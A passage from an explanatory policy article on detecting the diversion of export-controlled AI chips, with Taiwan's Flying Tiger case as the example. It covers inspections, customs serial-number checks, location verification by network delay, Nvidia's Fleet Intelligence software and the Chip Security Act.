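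Visits are expensive, and the US government can make few of them. In recent years the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has had only about a dozen export control officers abroad, who cover every kind of controlled product. The Trump administration requested US$450 million for the bureau for the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would still leave it short of resources. They suggest that the bureau accredit private auditors, which it does not yet do. The auditors would need to be independent of the seller, or they would have the same conflict of interest as the staff who visited Chief Telecom.

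Another proposal is for the bureau to pick a few chips at random by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby American embassy or trade office. Suppose that 16 of Flying Tiger's first 66 servers had already left Taiwan, and the bureau asked for one chip from each of five servers. The chance that all five servers were still in Taiwan would be about 24 per cent, so the request would expose the diversion roughly three times in four. If 50 had left, the request would almost certainly expose it.

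Researchers disagree about how secure this method is. Avellar and Grunewald rate it highly effective if staff can recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers. The CSET researchers concluded that mail-in checks are not secure enough, and that only physical inspections and location checks based on network delay meet all their criteria. Meeting the deadline would also be weaker evidence in Taiwan than in most countries, because Shanghai is only about two hours from Taipei by air.

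### Serial numbers and support requests

Super Micro's delivery list could have been useful at the port as well as in the data centre. If exporters had been required to declare serial numbers, and customs had held a list of servers whose buyers had promised to keep them in Taiwan, a computer could have flagged the shipments before they left, whether the papers named Japan, Indonesia or China as the destination.

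Warranty records are a slower check. A repair request from Shanghai for a server sold for use in Taiwan would be an obvious warning, but the manufacturer might wait a long time for one. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 older Nvidia processors in which operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, the 592 processors in the 74 servers would need fewer than three replacements a year. Other parts also break, but a buyer with spare machines could repair them without contacting the manufacturer.

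A lack of support requests can be a warning too. A company installing 130 new servers would normally need help with setup or software. If Flying Tiger never asked for any, Super Micro had a reason to call Chief Telecom.

Outsiders can also look for chips in public records. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace likely routes into China, including purchases by universities. This method needs no cooperation from the buyer, but private companies seldom publish what they buy. Indonesian trade data might have shown the 50 Keelung servers entering and leaving the country, but only afterwards.

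### Finding a chip by network delay

Location software can check thousands of chips without anybody travelling. The main proposal, set out in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, relies on the fact that signals take time to travel. The check works like this:

1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
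2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the reply in advance.
3. The landmark server stops the clock and checks the signature.
4. Software converts the reply time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
5. Other landmark servers repeat the test, and the chip must be somewhere within all of their limits.

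Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so the chip can be no farther away than half the reply time multiplied by that speed. If a landmark server in Taipei gets a reply after 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most 3 × 200 ÷ 2 = 300 kilometres away.

That rules out Shanghai, about 690 kilometres from Taipei, because a reply from there would take at least 6.9 milliseconds. It does not rule out Fuzhou, a mainland Chinese city about 250 kilometres away. A reply within 1 millisecond would put the chip within 100 kilometres of Taipei and rule out the whole mainland.

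A reply time gives a distance but no direction, so the result is a region. A circle with a radius of 300 kilometres covers about 283,000 square kilometres, nearly eight times the area of Taiwan. Cables rarely run straight, and network equipment and the chip take time to respond, so a chip across the street from the landmark server might reply as slowly as one 100 kilometres away.

More landmark servers can shrink the region. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a refinement that uses past measurements from each landmark server to estimate which locations inside the circle are most likely. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to tell a data centre in Taipei from a warehouse in Keelung,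 about 25 kilometres away, but good enough to tell Taipei from Shanghai.

A fast reply is much stronger evidence than a slow one, because a signal cannot travel faster than light but congestion can delay it. An inspector should therefore repeat a slow test before suspecting that the chip has moved. The method is also difficult to use in Taiwan because mainland China is so close. By contrast, Kuala Lumpur is more than 1,500 kilometres from China, so even a rough measurement could confirm that a chip was still in Malaysia.

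### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia already has software that estimates where processors are by measuring how long it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers, TechInformed reported, citing Reuters. The software, Fleet Intelligence, is a free and optional service for monitoring data centres. Nvidia announced it in 2025 in *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management*. Customers install a program that reports their processors' temperature, power use and faults, according to Nvidia's technical description. It also uses a signature from the chip to check each processor's identity and whether anyone has altered its settings.

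On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI processors, known as "neoclouds", to use Fleet Intelligence. The software covers more than 100,000 processors, and customers can use it to show American auditors where their products are. Nvidia will also continue its own site visits. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, which chips it would cover or what would happen to customers that refused.

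The signed identity check works on Blackwell chips, including the B300, and on the newer Vera Rubin generation. It does not work on the H100 and H200, which were in some of the servers in the American case. Reports do not give the use Flying Tiger declared for its servers, so it is unclear whether the new requirement would have applied to the company. If it had claimed to rent out computing power, the requirement would probably have applied.

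A company that plans to divert servers has no reason to install the software, so Nvidia would need to treat a server's failure to report as a warning. For example, it could require every server to report from the declared site within 30 days of delivery and hold back the buyer's further orders until all of them had.

### What each check could have caught

| Check | Earliest warning about the 74 servers | What it would have missed |
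|---|---|---|
| Repeat visit | When servers were absent from Chief Telecom | Anything that left after the visit |
| Serial numbers declared at customs | Before the servers left Taiwan | Cargo under a false description that nobody opened |
| Random request for chips | One or two days after a request, once servers had left | Servers still in Taiwan awaiting shipment |
| Support and warranty records | When the buyer asked for no help with setup, or someone in China requested a repair | Buyers who did their own repairs |
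| Location software | When the servers failed to report by a set date | The journey, while the servers were switched off |
| Tracker hidden in the cargo | When the cargo reached a port or a foreign country | Shipments that nobody already suspected |

American authorities have secretly placed trackers in some shipments at high risk of diversion, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker could have followed the 50 servers through Indonesia, where location software would not have found them because they were presumably in boxes.

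Only the customs check could have stopped all 74 servers before they left. After the first 66 had gone, a warning from any of the other checks would still have been useful if it came before Super Micro released the last 64, because eight of those allegedly reached China too.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make the Commerce Department require a way to verify whether advanced chips have been diverted. The bill covers chips that move within a foreign country as well as exports, so it could apply to a sale like the one to Flying Tiger.

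The department could choose the method. *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (House Rules Committee, July 2025) lists periodic site audits, location checks by network delay and certificates from American companies that keep secure control of the chips, and allows other methods. Flying Tiger could not have used the certificate option because it was not American. A site audit might have caught the company, but Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill specifies "periodic" audits rather than random ones, which gives anyone who knows the date of a visit time to prepare.

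The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment became public, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July the bill's supporters expected to add it to the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Tech* (2026), from Sen. Banks's office. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures that committee members want in the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Chip Security Act had not become law by then.

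Even if Congress passes the bill in December 2026, the department will have up to a year to introduce the first requirement. An earlier version allowed 180 days. The department would have the same one-year deadline for a rule requiring companies to report chips whose location they could not confirm. That rule might matter as much as the technology, since it would have required Super Micro to report any server it could not confirm was at Chief Telecom.

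Another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay people who report illegal exports. The Senate passed it in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Sen. Warner's office. In the Taiwan case, Wang of Super Micro allegedly took a share of the proceeds for keeping quiet. A reward would have given him a lawful way to make money by reporting what he knew.

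### Objections to location checks

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, has called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. The claim of infeasibility is harder to defend now that Nvidia has decided to require its own software, though it is easier to run a service for willing customers than to catch a determined smuggler.

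Checking servers' locations by network delay would be relatively inexpensive. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the software would cost less than US$1 million and that the landmark servers would cost US$2.5 million to US$12.5 million a year. Even the higher figure is less than the US$21.2 million that the fugitive Chen allegedly gained from 74 servers. The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks did. Inspections would still be needed to follow up warnings and to check secure data centres with no outside connection.

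Customers have more reason to worry about privacy. A location accurate to 32 kilometres reveals little about a business, but Fleet Intelligence also collects data on how heavily customers use their processors, which could be useful to a competitor. Nvidia has published the program's source code so that customers can see what it collects. A law could limit the mandatory report to the chip's identity and reply time, since a location check needs nothing else.

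Security is a harder problem. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key, which would make the signed reply unreliable. They propose identifying each processor by small differences in its hardware instead. Their method recognised processors with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small tests. Avellar and Grunewald add that the landmark servers also need protection, and suggest registering each chip at a specific site. For now, a good result from the software should reduce the number of visits but not replace them.

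Foreign customers may also fear that a chip that reports its location could be switched off from abroad. Schneier (2025) noted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* that China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over claims that its chips had location tracking and remote shutdown. CSIS, a Washington think tank, asks in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* whether built-in controls would erode global trust in American technology. Nvidia describes its program as read-only, meaning it cannot change the customer's machine, and outside experts can check this in the published code.

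Supporters reply that customers would be worse off without location checks. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that Washington would then have to either restrict exports broadly or accept more smuggling. The suspension of shipments to four Southeast Asian countries in November 2026 supports this argument. An honest data centre in Malaysia would probably rather report its location than wait for a licence, but it might stop favouring location checks if Washington required both.

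A chip's location also does not show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore that could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a serious limitation for rented computing power, where the chips never move. It matters much less for the Keelung servers. Flying Tiger had promised to keep them in Taiwan, so a reliable location in mainland China would have shown that it had broken its promise.
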